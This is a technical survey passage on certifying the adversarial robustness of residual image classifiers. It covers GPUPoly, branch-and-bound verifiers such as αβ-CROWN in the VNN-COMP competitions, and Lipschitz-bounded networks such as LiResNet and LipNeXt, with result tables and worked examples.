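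Most of the coefficients are zero, however. A neuron in a 3 × 3 convolution depends on only 3 × 3 × 64 = 576 neurons in the layer before, and on 5 × 5 × 64 = 1,600 in the layer before that. GPUPoly calculates the position and size of this window of neurons in advance and stores only the coefficients inside it. Storing 576 coefficients for each of the 65,536 neurons takes 0.15 gigabytes in single precision instead of 17. The first substitution through a convolution needs about 22 billion multiplications for one set of expressions, about 13,000 times fewer than with full matrices.

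The saving shrinks with depth. With a stride of 1, each 3 × 3 convolution widens the window by two, so after 16 of them the window covers the whole image. With a stride of 2, it grows much faster, from 3 to 7, 15 and 31. A neuron late in a ResNet-34 can therefore depend on every neuron in an early layer.

When the windows get this large, GPUPoly divides the work into chunks. Back-substitutions for different neurons are independent, so the program can calculate how much memory one needs and run as many at once as the card can hold. At the full width of 65,536 neurons, each needs about 4.2 megabytes, so the V100 could hold at most 3,800 and would need about 18 rounds for the layer. The published formula reserves twice as much memory, which would double the rounds. Chunking solves the memory problem but does not reduce the total computation.

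The final version of GPUPoly saves computation by first running a quick interval analysis. If the interval shows that a neuron is stable, its ReLU is exactly linear and a tighter interval would not improve the linear bound, so GPUPoly can skip that neuron's back-substitution. For the remaining neurons, GPUPoly uses back-substitution to compute tighter intervals, which it then uses in later layers.

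The benefit of this shortcut depends on how the network was trained. In CTBench, interval bounds left 1.26% of neurons unstable in a plain network trained with IBP at 2/255. At that rate, a network of 967,000 neurons would need back-substitution for only about 12,000 of them. Müller and colleagues found no speedup over ordinary DeepPoly on networks trained with PGD, presumably because interval bounds prove too few neurons stable.

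### Rounding errors

Rounding can invalidate a proof even if the mathematics is correct. Tsao and Talbot (2026), in *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification*, note that computers cannot represent simple decimals such as 0.1 exactly, and that the resulting errors can make a verifier unreliable. A margin that the verifier calculates as slightly positive might really be negative.

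The order of operations also affects the result. In single precision, 1 + 2⁻²⁴ rounds to 1, so (2⁻²⁴ + 1) − 1 gives 0, while 2⁻²⁴ + (1 − 1) gives 2⁻²⁴. On a graphics card, thousands of threads add numbers in an order that may differ from the order in the network's own computation.

GPUPoly therefore rounds the lower end of every interval down and the upper end up. In the example, the sum becomes [1, 1 + 2⁻²³], and subtracting 1 leaves [0, 2⁻²³], which contains both answers. The resulting proofs account for rounding errors in both the verifier and the network's calculations. Using intervals doubles the memory and more than doubles the computation, since multiplying two intervals takes four products. Programs cannot choose the rounding direction for each operation in PyTorch or TensorFlow, so Müller and colleagues had to write their own matrix routines.

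### Networks trained to be certifiable

For each network, Müller and colleagues tried to certify the correctly classified images among the first 500 test images. They ran GPUPoly on a V100 and compared it with DeepPoly, which ran on a 14-core processor, and with HBox, the hybrid zonotope verifier built into DiffAI, which ran on the same V100. HBox does not account for rounding errors. The table covers the networks trained with DiffAI. The radius is 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR-10, and the times are average seconds per image.

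| Network | Neurons | Correct images | Proved, HBox | Proved, GPUPoly | Time, HBox | Time, DeepPoly on CPU | Time, GPUPoly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ConvBig | 48,000 | 487 | 439 | 441 | 0.05 | 12 | 0.35 |
| CIFAR-10, ConvBig | 62,000 | 226 | 121 | 127 | 0.09 | 38 | 0.5 |
| CIFAR-10, ConvLarge | 230,000 | 232 | 131 | 138 | 0.27 | 309 | 2.5 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-Tiny | 311,000 | 184 | 118 | 127 | 0.29 | not run | 5.0 |
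| CIFAR-10, SkipNet-18 | 558,000 | 168 | 130 | 140 | 6.0 | not run | 41 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 558,000 | 193 | 129 | 139 | 6.3 | not run | 26 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-34 | 967,000 | 174 | 103 | 114 | 16 | not run | 59 |

On the plain networks, DeepPoly and GPUPoly certified the same number of images, but GPUPoly was 34 to 124 times faster. On the four residual networks, GPUPoly certified between 66% and 83% of the correctly classified images. It certified 40 more images than HBox in total, which raises certified accuracy by an average of two percentage points, but took 4 to 17 times as long.

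At least some of these trained networks probably differ from those in the 2019 DiffAI study. ResNet-18 classified 38.6% of the 500 images correctly, compared with 32.3% of the full test set in that study, and chance would not easily explain a difference this large.

For the DiffAI-trained residual networks, the first version of GPUPoly also stopped back-substitution early, at the end of the first residual block it met on the way back, and inserted that layer's numerical bounds. Continuing to the input had not noticeably improved the results. *Scalable and Modular Robustness Analysis of Deep Neural Networks* later tested the same idea on eight plain networks with up to 88,544 neurons and found that each further step back brought a smaller gain.

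The first version's 59 seconds is about 1,700 times as long as the final version's 34.5 milliseconds. Skipping stable neurons probably accounts for much of the improvement, but the 59 seconds is an average, which a few slow images can raise considerably. In the DiffAI study, ResNet-34 classified about 3,500 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images correctly. Certifying these would take more than 57 hours with the first version and about two minutes with the final version.

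### Networks with standard or adversarial training

The other five networks had no certified training, so the experiments use smaller radii:

| Network | Training | Neurons | Radius | Correct images | Proved, HBox | Proved, GPUPoly | Time, HBox | Time, GPUPoly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 6 × 500 | Standard | 3,010 | 8/255 | 493 | 0 | 334 | 0.001 | 0.08 |
| MNIST, ConvSuper | Standard | 88,000 | 8/255 | 495 | 0 | 428 | 0.05 | 1.6 |
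| CIFAR-10, 6 × 500 | Standard | 3,010 | 1/500 | 282 | 1 | 219 | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-Tiny | PGD | 311,000 | 1/500 | 391 | 0 | 322 | 0.29 | 20 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | PGD | 558,000 | 1/500 | 419 | 0 | 324 | 6.8 | 1,021 |

Linear bounds make a much bigger difference here. HBox verified none of the 810 images on the two residual networks, while GPUPoly verified 646, or 80%. GPUPoly took an average of 17 minutes per image on the PGD-trained ResNet-18, almost 40 times as long as on the DiffAI-trained one, and about five days for all 419 images. It had to substitute all the way back to the input on the PGD-trained networks because stopping early lost too much precision.

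The high success rate on CIFAR-10 is weak evidence of practical robustness, however, because a radius of 1/500 is only about half a step on the usual 0-to-255 pixel scale. If images are stored with whole-number pixel values, the allowed box around an image contains no other image. Müller and colleagues write that all their radii are significantly larger than 1/255, but the radius in these experiments is smaller. The DiffAI-trained networks were tested at a radius almost 16 times as large, so the shares proved in the two tables can't be compared directly.

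### What other verifiers could handle

Solvers based on satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) treat the network as a set of logical and arithmetic constraints and search for an input that violates the desired property. The best known, Reluplex, could handle only very small networks, according to Singh and colleagues. Its main benchmark was 45 aircraft collision avoidance networks with 300 hidden neurons each, while ResNet-34 has more than 3,000 times as many.

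Mixed-integer solvers represent each unstable ReLU with a binary variable, so the size of network they can handle depends on how many neurons are unstable as well as on the total. Gowal and colleagues ran an exact solver on interval-trained CIFAR-10 networks with up to 230,000 neurons, but it was too slow for their wide residual network, which had 1.8 million. A solver that handles a large certifiably trained network may still fail on a much smaller one with standard training.

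Semidefinite methods track products of pairs of neuron values, which gives tighter bounds than using separate lines for each ReLU. For 967,000 neurons, the full matrix of these products would take about 7.5 terabytes in double precision. Müller and colleagues group these methods with other precise but incomplete verifiers that could handle around 100,000 neurons, but do not give a separate limit for each method.

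On a CPU, DeepPoly could verify ConvLarge, a plain network with 230,000 neurons, but it took more than five minutes per image. Müller and colleagues stopped it after two hours on the PGD-trained ResNet-18, when it had not finished a single image. A faster processor alone would not have solved the problem. Zhang and colleagues wrote a PyTorch version of the same linear bounds for graphics cards, but it ran out of memory on the smallest convolutional network tested, which had 48,000 neurons.

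### Undecided images and later tools

GPUPoly certified 114 of the 174 images that ResNet-34 classified correctly and failed to certify the other 60. Because GPUPoly is incomplete, some of those 60 may still be robust, so 114 is a lower bound on the number of robust images.

An attack can settle some of these cases by finding a perturbation that changes the network's answer. ETH Zurich's *ETH Robustness Analyzer for Neural Networks (ERAN)*, a collection of verifiers that includes GPUPoly, searches for such a perturbation whenever a proof fails. It reports each correctly classified image as "Verified safe", "Verified unsafe" or "Failed", where "Failed" means undecided.

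ERAN also includes PRIMA, a later verifier that starts from GPUPoly's bounds on convolutional networks and tightens them by considering several ReLUs together. ETH Zurich tested PRIMA at 8/255 on a residual network from Wong and colleagues, apparently the one with 107,496 neurons, since the accuracies match. The network classified 289 of the first 1,000 test images correctly, and PRIMA certified 249 in an average of 63.5 seconds each. The published upper bound on the number of robust images was 253, so PRIMA failed to certify at most four robust images. The exact linear bounds of Wong and colleagues had certified 21.8% of the full test set, compared with PRIMA's 24.9% of these 1,000 images.

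Certified training was again the deciding factor. On ConvBig, a PGD-trained plain network, PRIMA certified 483 images at the smaller radius of 2/255, and the upper bound was 613. Up to 130 images were left undecided, even though ConvBig has fewer neurons than the residual network and PRIMA used a mixed-integer solver for part of it and took almost three times as long per image.

*Scalable and Modular Robustness Analysis of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) introduced a later linear-bound tool that also ran on ResNet-34, the largest network GPUPoly handled. *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) still uses DeepPoly's back-substitution, applying it to networks that encode data for noisy channels. For residual networks with well over a million neurons, such as DenseNet-100 and the wide residual network of Gowal and colleagues, the published certificates came from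 interval bounds alone.

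## Branch-and-bound verifiers on residual networks

GPUPoly computes only one set of linear bounds per image, which left 60 of ResNet-34's 174 correctly classified images undecided. A branch-and-bound verifier goes further by splitting the problem where the bounds are too loose and bounding each part again. In a 2026 competition, the verifier αβ-CROWN settled 160 of 200 CIFAR-100 images on residual networks, the larger of which has 286,820 ReLUs. Plain linear bounds had failed to prove any of these images robust.

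### Optimized linear bounds

αβ-CROWN is built on auto_LiRPA and begins with the same backward pass. Where CROWN fixes the slope α of each lower line at 0 or 1, αβ-CROWN adjusts it by gradient ascent to raise the final bound.

Take a residual block that computes y = x + 2·ReLU(−x), with x in [−1, 1]. This is the absolute value of x, so its true minimum is 0. The lower line for the ReLU is −αx, which gives

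y ≥ x − 2αx = (1 − 2α)x ≥ −|1 − 2α|

CROWN sets α = 0 here and gives a bound of −1, the same as interval arithmetic. Setting α = 1 also gives −1. With α = 0.5, the two paths cancel and the bound is 0.

Every α from 0 to 1 gives a valid bound, so the verifier can stop the ascent at any time. αβ-CROWN also optimizes the bounds of hidden layers together with the final bound. A tighter hidden-layer bound can show that a neuron is stable, so the verifier doesn't need to split it.

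### Splits and multipliers

*Beta-CROWN* (2021) introduced the method that αβ-CROWN uses to handle splits. Each split divides the allowed inputs according to whether one unstable neuron is on or off. The verifier splits a part again, on another neuron, only if it can't yet prove robustness for that part.

For the two-neuron network from the first section, splitting on h₂ gave a margin of at least 1 where h₂ ≥ 0 and at least 2 where h₂ ≤ 0. The bound of 2 is too low because the calculation minimized over the whole input box. The minimum fell at the input (1, 0), which belongs to the other part because h₂ is 1 there.

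αβ-CROWN corrects this with a multiplier β ≥ 0 for each split. Where h₂ ≤ 0, the product βh₂ is never positive, so adding it to the margin gives a valid lower bound:

m ≥ x₁ + x₂ + 1 + β(x₁ − x₂) = (1 + β)x₁ + (1 − β)x₂ + 1

With β = 0 the bound is 2, as before. With β = 1 it is 2x₁ + 1, which is at least 3, the true minimum for this part. The verifier finds β by gradient ascent, as it does α. In the backward pass, β changes only the coefficient at the split neuron, so it adds little computation.

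A linear-programming solver can handle the same constraints, but *Beta-CROWN* notes that such solvers are slower than bound propagation and can't use a graphics card to run faster. In bound propagation, all subproblems use the same network weights and differ only in their splits, slopes and multipliers, so the card can process many of them together, like a batch of images.

Once the verifier has split every unstable neuron in a subproblem, the network is linear there and the best multipliers give the exact minimum. The method can therefore, in principle, prove or disprove robustness for every image.

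### How k neurons can give 2 to the power k cases

Each unstable neuron can double the number of cases, but a verifier avoids most of these cases when it can prove a subproblem without splitting every unstable neuron.

A network made of k copies of the two-neuron network, each with its own two inputs, shows how much this saves. Its overall margin is the sum of the k copies' margins minus (k − 0.25). Each copy's margin has a minimum of 1, so the overall margin has a minimum of 0.25 and the network is robust. Before any split, linear bounds give only 0.5 per copy. For four copies, the bound on the overall margin is 2 − 3.75 = −1.75, which is too low to prove robustness.

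A split raises a copy's bound to 1 if its neuron is on. If the neuron is off, the bound rises to 3 with the multiplier or 2 without it. With the first of four neurons off, the overall bound is 3 + 1.5 − 3.75 = 0.75, so the verifier has proved eight of the 16 cases at once. Without the multiplier, the bound is −0.25 and the verifier must split again. The table gives the total number of subproblems that the verifier must prove.

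| Unstable neurons | All cases | Subproblems without multipliers | Subproblems with multipliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 6 | 5 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 60 | 26 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 2,745 | 431 |

The multipliers help more as k grows, but the number of subproblems still rises by about a third with each extra neuron and would have more than 120 digits for 1,000 neurons.

Certified training makes the search practical by reducing k, the number of unstable ReLUs. If it narrows the interval for h₂ from [−1, 3] to [0, 2], the neuron is always active and the verifier doesn't need to split it. But even if only 1% of 286,820 ReLUs remain unstable, that is almost 2,900 neurons, so the verifier can finish only if a few well-chosen splits settle most of the cases.

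### Constraints that involve several neurons

MN-BaB, the ETH Zurich verifier used in CTBench, needs fewer splits because it bounds groups of neurons together. In the DeepPoly example from the previous section, separate upper lines for z₁ and z₂ gave a maximum of 3 for their sum, although the true maximum is 2. Adding the joint constraint z₁ + z₂ ≤ 2 removes this error without a split. *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (Müller, Brix and colleagues, 2022) reports that MN-BaB computes these constraints on the CPU and does the main bound propagation on the GPU. MN-BaB came second in that year's competition.

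αβ-CROWN can also add constraints, called cutting planes, during the search. One of its components, BICCOS, derives them from subproblems that the verifier has already proved. In the four-copy example, suppose that the verifier proves the case with the first neuron on and the second off. The search wouldn't return to this case anyway, so a constraint that only excluded it would save little. But the bound is positive whenever the second neuron is off, whatever the first one does. BICCOS looks for decisions that a proof didn't need and drops them. Here this leaves the constraint that any counterexample must have the second neuron on, which rules out eight of the 16 cases instead of four.

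Clip-and-Verify uses the constraints from splits to shrink the input region. In the two-neuron network, x₁ lies in [1, 3] and x₂ in [0, 2]. Where h₂ ≤ 0, x₁ can't exceed x₂, so both must lie in [1, 2]. Even interval arithmetic on this smaller box shows that the margin is at least 3, the same bound that the best multiplier gives. Shrinking the box can also make other neurons stable. A neuron with input x₁ + x₂ − 1.5 is unstable on the original box, where its input can be as low as −0.5, but always active on the smaller one, where its input is at least 0.5.

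*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) lists BICCOS among the methods in αβ-CROWN but doesn't mention Clip-and-Verify. The competition scores αβ-CROWN as a whole, so its results can't show how many additional images either technique helps verify on a residual network.

### The residual networks in VNN-COMP

VNN-COMP is an annual competition, held since 2020, whose organizers run every verifier on cloud computers of equal cost. The αβ-CROWN team supplied five residual networks for the 2022 edition. The table gives their sizes and accuracy at a radius of 1/255, as Müller, Brix and colleagues report. The attack column gives the share of images that the network still classified correctly after 100 PGD steps from each of 20 random starts.

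| Network | Residual blocks | ReLUs | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Proved by CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, small | 4 | 55,460 | 51.61% | 37.92% | 20.14% |
| CIFAR-100, medium | 8 | 55,460 | 54.57% | 40.42% | 29.08% |
| CIFAR-100, large | 8 | 286,820 | 53.24% | 39.31% | 29.89% |
| CIFAR-100, super | 9 | 68,836 | 53.95% | 38.83% | 27.53% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, medium | 8 | 172,296 | 35.04% | 21.85% | 13.51% |

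The small and medium networks have the same published ReLU count despite their different depths, so one of the counts may be a misprint. The large network has 19 convolutional and two fully connected layers, and its design is almost the same as a standard ResNet-18. It has about half as many neurons as the ResNet-18 that DiffAI trained.

The team trained the networks on a mixture of CROWN-IBP loss and adversarial loss, with a CROWN-IBP weight of 0.95 for the small and medium CIFAR-100 networks and 0.99 for the others. CROWN-IBP alone gave networks that interval bounds could verify easily but that had low accuracy, while adversarial training alone gave networks that the team couldn't verify. The mixture produced networks that interval bounds can't certify directly but a strong verifier can.

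CROWN proved robustness for slightly more images on the large network than on the medium one, even though the large network has five times as many ReLUs. A higher weight on the certified loss may have helped, but the extra neurons alone evidently didn't make the bounds useless.

The 2026 edition kept the medium and large CIFAR-100 networks, with 100 images each, and the Tiny-ImageNet network, with 200. The time limit was 100 seconds per image, compared with 200 to 300 seconds in 2022. In both years the team removed every image that CROWN could prove robust. In 2022 it also removed images on which an attack succeeded. The 2026 edition kept some of these, about 18% of the CIFAR-100 set, to catch verifiers that wrongly certify images as robust.

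The parameter counts in the 2022 edition are four times those in the 2026 edition, for example 15.2 million against 3.8 million for the large network. A single-precision parameter takes four bytes, so the older figures may be file sizes in bytes. The Tiny-ImageNet network is listed with 64 × 64 images but only 9,408 input values, which fits images cropped to 56 × 56.

### What each tool solved

Ten of the 13 tools in the 2026 competition entered these two benchmarks. A tool could solve an image by proving the network robust on it or by finding a counterexample, an allowed input that the network misclassifies. The table combines the results for the two CIFAR-100 networks.

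| Tool | CIFAR-100, proved | CIFAR-100, counterexamples | CIFAR-100, unsolved | Tiny-ImageNet, proved | Tiny-ImageNet, counterexamples | Tiny-ImageNet, unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| αβ-CROWN | 127 | 33 | 40 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Vibecheck | 125 | 33 | 42 | 139 | 39 | 22 |
| NeuralSAT | 104 | 33 | 63 | 100 | 36 | 64 |
| NNV | 93 | 12 | 95 | 80 | 10 | 110 |
| Bright | 89 | 33 | 78 | 104 | 36 | 60 |
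| PyRAT | 88 | 31 | 81 | 75 | 35 | 90 |
| ACT | 35 | 14 | 151 | 0 | 0 | 200 |
| SuperSimple | 0 | 33 | 167 | 0 | 35 | 165 |
| n2v | 0 | 32 | 168 | 0 | 35 | 165 |
| CORA | 0 | 0 | 200 | 0 | 0 | 200 |

The zeros for CORA, and for ACT on Tiny-ImageNet, are inferred from the tools' absence from the results tables. Both tools entered, and Ladner and colleagues leave a tool out of a benchmark's table if it timed out on every image.

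The two leading tools, αβ-CROWN and Vibecheck, are nearly level. Vibecheck is new, and its developers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. Like αβ-CROWN, it combines optimized slopes with branch and bound on a graphics card. Vibecheck's results make it less likely that αβ-CROWN leads only because its team chose the networks and images.

SuperSimple combines an attack with CROWN and optimized slopes but never splits a neuron. It found about as many counterexamples as the leading verifiers but proved no image robust. This is only limited evidence that the proofs depend on splitting, because SuperSimple ran without a graphics card and some of its optimizations may have run out of time.

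NNV's proofs need more caution because, for large networks, it can use a statistical method that gives only probabilistic guarantees, and the results don't separate these from full proofs.

No tool received a penalty for a wrong answer on either benchmark. Some claimed proofs could still be wrong, since the organizers can catch a false one only if another tool finds a valid counterexample.

### Three reasons for a missing proof

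A verifier may fail to prove that a network is robust on an image because it can't run on the network, its bounds are too loose, or it runs out of time. Each problem needs a different remedy, but VNN-COMP gives zero points whether the verifier hits a program error, answers "unknown" or times out.

More time won't help a verifier that lacks support for one of the network's operations or needs more memory than the computer has. The 2026 tables don't show any tool failing on these residual networks for either reason, but Agate, nnenum and SobolBox didn't enter and may have had such limits. Agate couldn't handle operations whose output shape depends on the input, and nnenum had only just gained partial support for residual connections.

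When an incomplete verifier finishes and returns "unknown", the problem is loose bounds. CROWN returned "unknown" on every robust image in the two benchmarks because the selection had removed the images it could prove robust. A tighter method fixes this problem, as the proofs from αβ-CROWN show.

Loose bounds usually cause a complete verifier to time out, because it has to split more neurons. In an extreme case, MN-BaB proved none of ten images robust on the PGD-trained network of Mao and colleagues. That network has fewer neurons than the large CIFAR-100 network, so the difficulty comes from its training rather than its size.

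Some images need only a little more time. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) lists times for individual images from the same CIFAR-100 benchmark. Some proofs took under nine seconds and others more than 70. One tool took between 75 and 78 seconds on many images, and it would have lost all of those results under a 60-second limit.

Kaulen and colleagues warn that hard cases often can't be solved with a reasonable amount of computation. The resulting timeouts can distort comparisons between networks, as with two plain seven-layer CIFAR-10 networks trained with MTL-IBP. αβ-CROWN had 1,000 seconds per image at a radius of 2/255. On the standard network, it certified 66.04% of the test images and timed out on 6.58%. On a wider version, it certified 60.28% and timed out on 14.33%. The wider network might still be more robust, since its certified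 accuracy would be 74.61% if every image that timed out were robust, compared with 72.62% for the standard one.

### From selected images to a whole test set

A solve rate of 80% in the competition is not a certified accuracy, because the image selection leaves out misclassified images and those that are easy to prove robust, and because finding a counterexample also counts as a success for the tool.

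The accuracies from 2022 nevertheless put limits on the certified accuracy. For the large CIFAR-100 network, it is at least 29.89%, the share that CROWN proved, and at most 39.31%, the accuracy under attack. In the competition, 33 CIFAR-100 images had counterexamples, and αβ-CROWN proved 127 of the other 167, or 76%. If it proved the same share of the images that withstood the attack but that CROWN did not prove, certified accuracy would be roughly 37% for the large network and 38% for the medium one. The same calculation for Tiny-ImageNet gives about 21%.

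These estimates depend on the selected images being typical and on αβ-CROWN doing equally well on both CIFAR-100 networks, since the published total combines the two. They also suggest that certifying a full test set is practical. On the large network, about 940 of 10,000 images would need branch and bound. At 100 seconds each, these would take at most 26 hours on the competition's A10G graphics card, plus the time for CROWN and the attack.

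The result for Tiny-ImageNet is less encouraging for residual networks. At the same radius, the plain seven-layer network trained with MTL-IBP in CTBench had a certified accuracy of 27.73%. No verifier could certify the residual network to that level, because the network classified only 21.85% of the images correctly under attack. The two networks differ in training method as well as architecture, so the gap isn't necessarily due to the residual connections.

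### Networks of 100,000 to 1 million neurons

The table shows which of the three limits applies at each size, assuming certified or mixed training and a verifier that uses linear bounds.

| Neurons | Can the program run? | Are the bounds tight enough? | Is there time to branch? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Yes | For most robust images, with splits | Usually, within 100 seconds |
| 500,000 | Yes, without branching | For most correctly classified images | No competition result |
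| 1 million | Yes, without branching | For about two thirds of correctly classified images on one network | No competition result, probably only for a few splits |

The evidence for 100,000 neurons is good, since the competition networks include some smaller and some larger than that. There is no comparable evidence at the other two sizes, because the largest residual classifier in the 2022 and 2026 editions has 286,820 ReLUs. The entries for larger networks rely on GPUPoly, which doesn't branch.

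Time is probably the main obstacle at 500,000 neurons. The first version of GPUPoly took 26 seconds per image on the DiffAI-trained ResNet-18. At that speed, a verifier that handles subproblems one at a time could compute bounds for only three of them within a 100-second limit. On the PGD-trained version, the first set of bounds alone would take 17 minutes, which exceeds the limit.

GPUPoly's final version is far faster, taking 34.5 milliseconds per proof on a residual network of about a million neurons. At that speed, a verifier could calculate bounds about 2,900 times in 100 seconds, enough to split fully on ten neurons. A branch-and-bound verifier can get through more subproblems in that time by processing them in batches and reusing the hidden-layer bounds from before a split. But if 1% of the neurons, or 10,000, were unstable, almost every branch would still have to end in a proof after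 very few splits.

A large number of neurons doesn't by itself prevent αβ-CROWN from running. In 2026 it solved all 18 instances for VGG-16, a plain network with 13.6 million neurons, within a total time limit of six hours. These instances range from changes to a single pixel to changes across the whole image, and a small enough change leaves few neurons unstable. The results are therefore weak evidence about whether αβ-CROWN could certify a ResNet-34 at 8/255.

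## Residual networks with a built-in Lipschitz bound

The verifiers described so far bound a finished network's neurons again for every image. Designers can avoid this step by building a network whose Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which it can increase the distance between two inputs, can be bounded from its weights. Certifying an image then takes a single forward pass, using this bound to compare the winning score's lead with the radius. By January 2026 such networks had reached two billion parameters on ImageNet. Their certificates use the ℓ2 norm instead of ℓ∞, so the results can't be compared directly with those in earlier sections.

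### From a margin to a radius

The ℓ2 norm measures a perturbation by ordinary distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Let F(x) be the list of class scores, and let L be a number with

‖F(x + δ) − F(x)‖₂ ≤ L‖δ‖₂

for every input x and every perturbation δ. Within radius ε, the list of scores can then move by at most Lε. The margin of the correct class y over another class j shrinks fastest if the two scores move towards each other by Lε/√2 each, which takes √2·Lε off the margin. The network is therefore robust at x if

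F_y(x) − F_j(x) > √2·Lε for every other class j.

*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial survey of the field, gives the certified radius as the smallest margin divided by √2·L. For L = 1 and a radius of 36/255, the usual choice in this literature, the correct class must lead every other class by about 0.2.

A large margin does not certify robustness if the Lipschitz constant L is unknown. Brau and colleagues plot the margin of an ordinary ResNet-56 around one CIFAR-10 image. It falls from 10.2 to zero within a distance of about 0.07, so L must be at least 100. In the same comparison, a network with L = 1 has a certified radius of 0.24 from a margin of only 0.34.

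The bound L depends on the weights and not on the image, so training computes it once per batch instead of once per image. After training, one calculation is enough for the whole test set. The number of neurons largely determines how much computation interval and linear bounds need, but it has much less effect on the computation of L.

The simplest way to bound L is to multiply the layers' constants. A linear layer's constant is its spectral norm, the largest factor by which its matrix can lengthen a vector, and a ReLU's constant is 1. The product is always a valid bound but can be far too large. For example, if one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next does the opposite, the two together leave every input unchanged. Their true constant is 1, but the product is 4.

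### Linear residual blocks

Skip connections make the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants an even looser bound. If the layers g in a block y = x + g(x) have Lipschitz constant L, the simple bound for the block is 1 + L. Like interval arithmetic, this bound ignores any cancellation between the two branches.

For example, the scalar block y = x − 0.3x multiplies every distance by 0.7, but the quick bound is 1 + 0.3 = 1.3. As with intervals, this overestimate multiplies from block to block, and the certified radius shrinks accordingly.

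In 2023, Kai Hu, Matt Fredrikson and three co-authors introduced LiResNet, which removes this problem by making the residual branch linear. The block computes

y = x + Wx = (I + W)x

where W is a convolution and I is the identity. The nonlinear functions come between blocks, outside the skip connections. The constant of the block is the spectral norm of I + W, which a program can calculate directly. In the scalar example, this gives |1 − 0.3| = 0.7. With two coordinates and a W that multiplies them by −0.5 and 0.2, I + W multiplies them by 0.5 and 1.2, so its norm is 1.2, and the quick bound would have been 1.5.

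The skip connection changes where training starts. With small initial weights, each block is close to the identity, so signals and gradients can pass through many blocks without fading. The connection adds no expressive power here, because I + W is also a linear map.

LiResNet estimates the norms with power iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by the matrix and its transpose until the vector settles in the direction that the matrix stretches most. For a convolution, each iteration takes about as long as passing two extra images through the layer, and LiResNet estimates each norm only once per batch.

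A residual branch can also keep its nonlinearity if the block's design guarantees the bound. The CPL layer, which Brau and colleagues describe along with similar designs, computes

y = x − (2/‖W‖²)·Wᵀ·ReLU(Wx + b)

and never increases distances, whatever W is. With a single input, W = 1 and b = 0, it becomes x − 2·ReLU(x), which equals −|x|. This has constant 1, while the quick bound is 3.

### The EMMA loss

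A known Lipschitz constant L helps only if the margins are large enough, so the training loss has to include the radius ε. *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* introduced GloRo, the method LiResNet builds on, which adds an artificial class whose score is the highest rival score plus √2·Lε. If the correct class still has the highest score, the image is certified. But the artificial class depends on only one rival. On a dataset with many classes, the closest rival can change from one epoch to the next, so training keeps switching between targets.

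LiResNet's loss, EMMA (short for Efficient Margin Maximization), penalizes the worst case for all rivals at once. Let Kⱼ bound how fast the margin over class j can change. Then

L_EMMA = log [1 + sum over j ≠ y of exp(F_j + εⱼKⱼ − F_y)]

Here εⱼ is the target radius ε if the network can certify that radius against class j. If it can't, εⱼ is the largest radius it can certify, or zero if class j scores higher than the correct class.

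Suppose the correct class scores 2.0, two rivals score 1.5 and 0.5, both constants Kⱼ are 2, and ε is 0.5. The full penalty would add 1 to each rival's score. The weaker rival gets the full penalty because its new score, 1.5, is still below 2.0. The stronger rival would rise to 2.5, above the correct class, so EMMA raises it only to a tie at 2.0. The loss is 0.96, compared with 0.60 for ordinary cross-entropy. This limit keeps the loss from requiring margins early in training that the network is far from reaching, and the required margins grow as the network's margins grow. Because the constants Kⱼ are part of the loss, gradient descent also reduces them.

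With these two changes, LiResNet reached 45.6% clean accuracy and 35.0% certified accuracy at a radius of 36/255 on ImageNet. Its developers describe this as the first time deterministic guarantees had scaled to ImageNet. The interval-based results in earlier sections used a version of ImageNet scaled down to 64 by 64 pixels.

### Why later networks use orthogonal matrices

LiResNet gets a good bound for each block but multiplies these bounds together, and the product can be loose when different blocks stretch different directions. Orthogonal matrices avoid this problem. They preserve the length of every vector, so the Lipschitz constant of a chain of them and the product of their norms are both exactly 1.

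The nonlinear function should also preserve length as far as possible. A ReLU loses the distance between negative inputs, so many networks of this kind instead use MinMax, which sorts pairs of values and loses none of them. Residual connections can partly make up for the ReLU's weakness. According to Brau and colleagues, residual ReLU networks with Lipschitz constant 1 can approximate any scalar function with Lipschitz constant 1 on a bounded region. It is still unknown whether the same holds for functions with several outputs, such as classifiers.

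The expensive part is keeping the matrices orthogonal while gradient descent changes them. A penalty on ‖WᵀW − I‖² pulls them in the right direction but guarantees nothing. Most methods therefore let training change free parameters θ and convert these into an orthogonal matrix. The Cayley transform, for example, computes

(I − A)(I + A)⁻¹, where A = θ − θᵀ

This requires a matrix inverse for each layer and batch, and the backward pass has to differentiate through that inverse. For convolutions, methods such as BRONet do the conversion in frequency space, which adds Fourier transforms and complex numbers to every layer.

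### How LipNeXt avoids the conversion

LipNeXt updates the orthogonal matrices directly. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, multiply each matrix X by a small rotation at every training step:

X_new = X·exp(Δ), where Δᵀ = −Δ

The matrix exponential of such a Δ is always orthogonal, so X stays orthogonal too. Computing the exponential exactly would take too long, but large networks train with small learning rates, which keep Δ small. If the norm of Δ is below 0.05, LipNeXt approximates the exponential as I + Δ + Δ²/2. It adds one or two more terms for larger updates and computes the full exponential only if the norm is 1 or more. Below 1, an update needs at most five extra matrix multiplications.

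Because the series is shortened, a rotation by 0.03 radians in two dimensions lengthens vectors by about one part in ten million. After 10,000 such steps in the same direction, the error reaches 0.1%. If each of 64 matrices in a chain had this error, the network's true Lipschitz constant could be 1.07, and radii certified with a constant of 1 would be 7% too large. At the end of each epoch, LipNeXt therefore computes a singular value decomposition X = UΣVᵀ and replaces X with UVᵀ, the closest orthogonal matrix. It also averages recent updates every few steps to stabilize training. Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at radius 36/255 fell from 73.2% to 72.3% without the decomposition and to 72.4% without the averaging.

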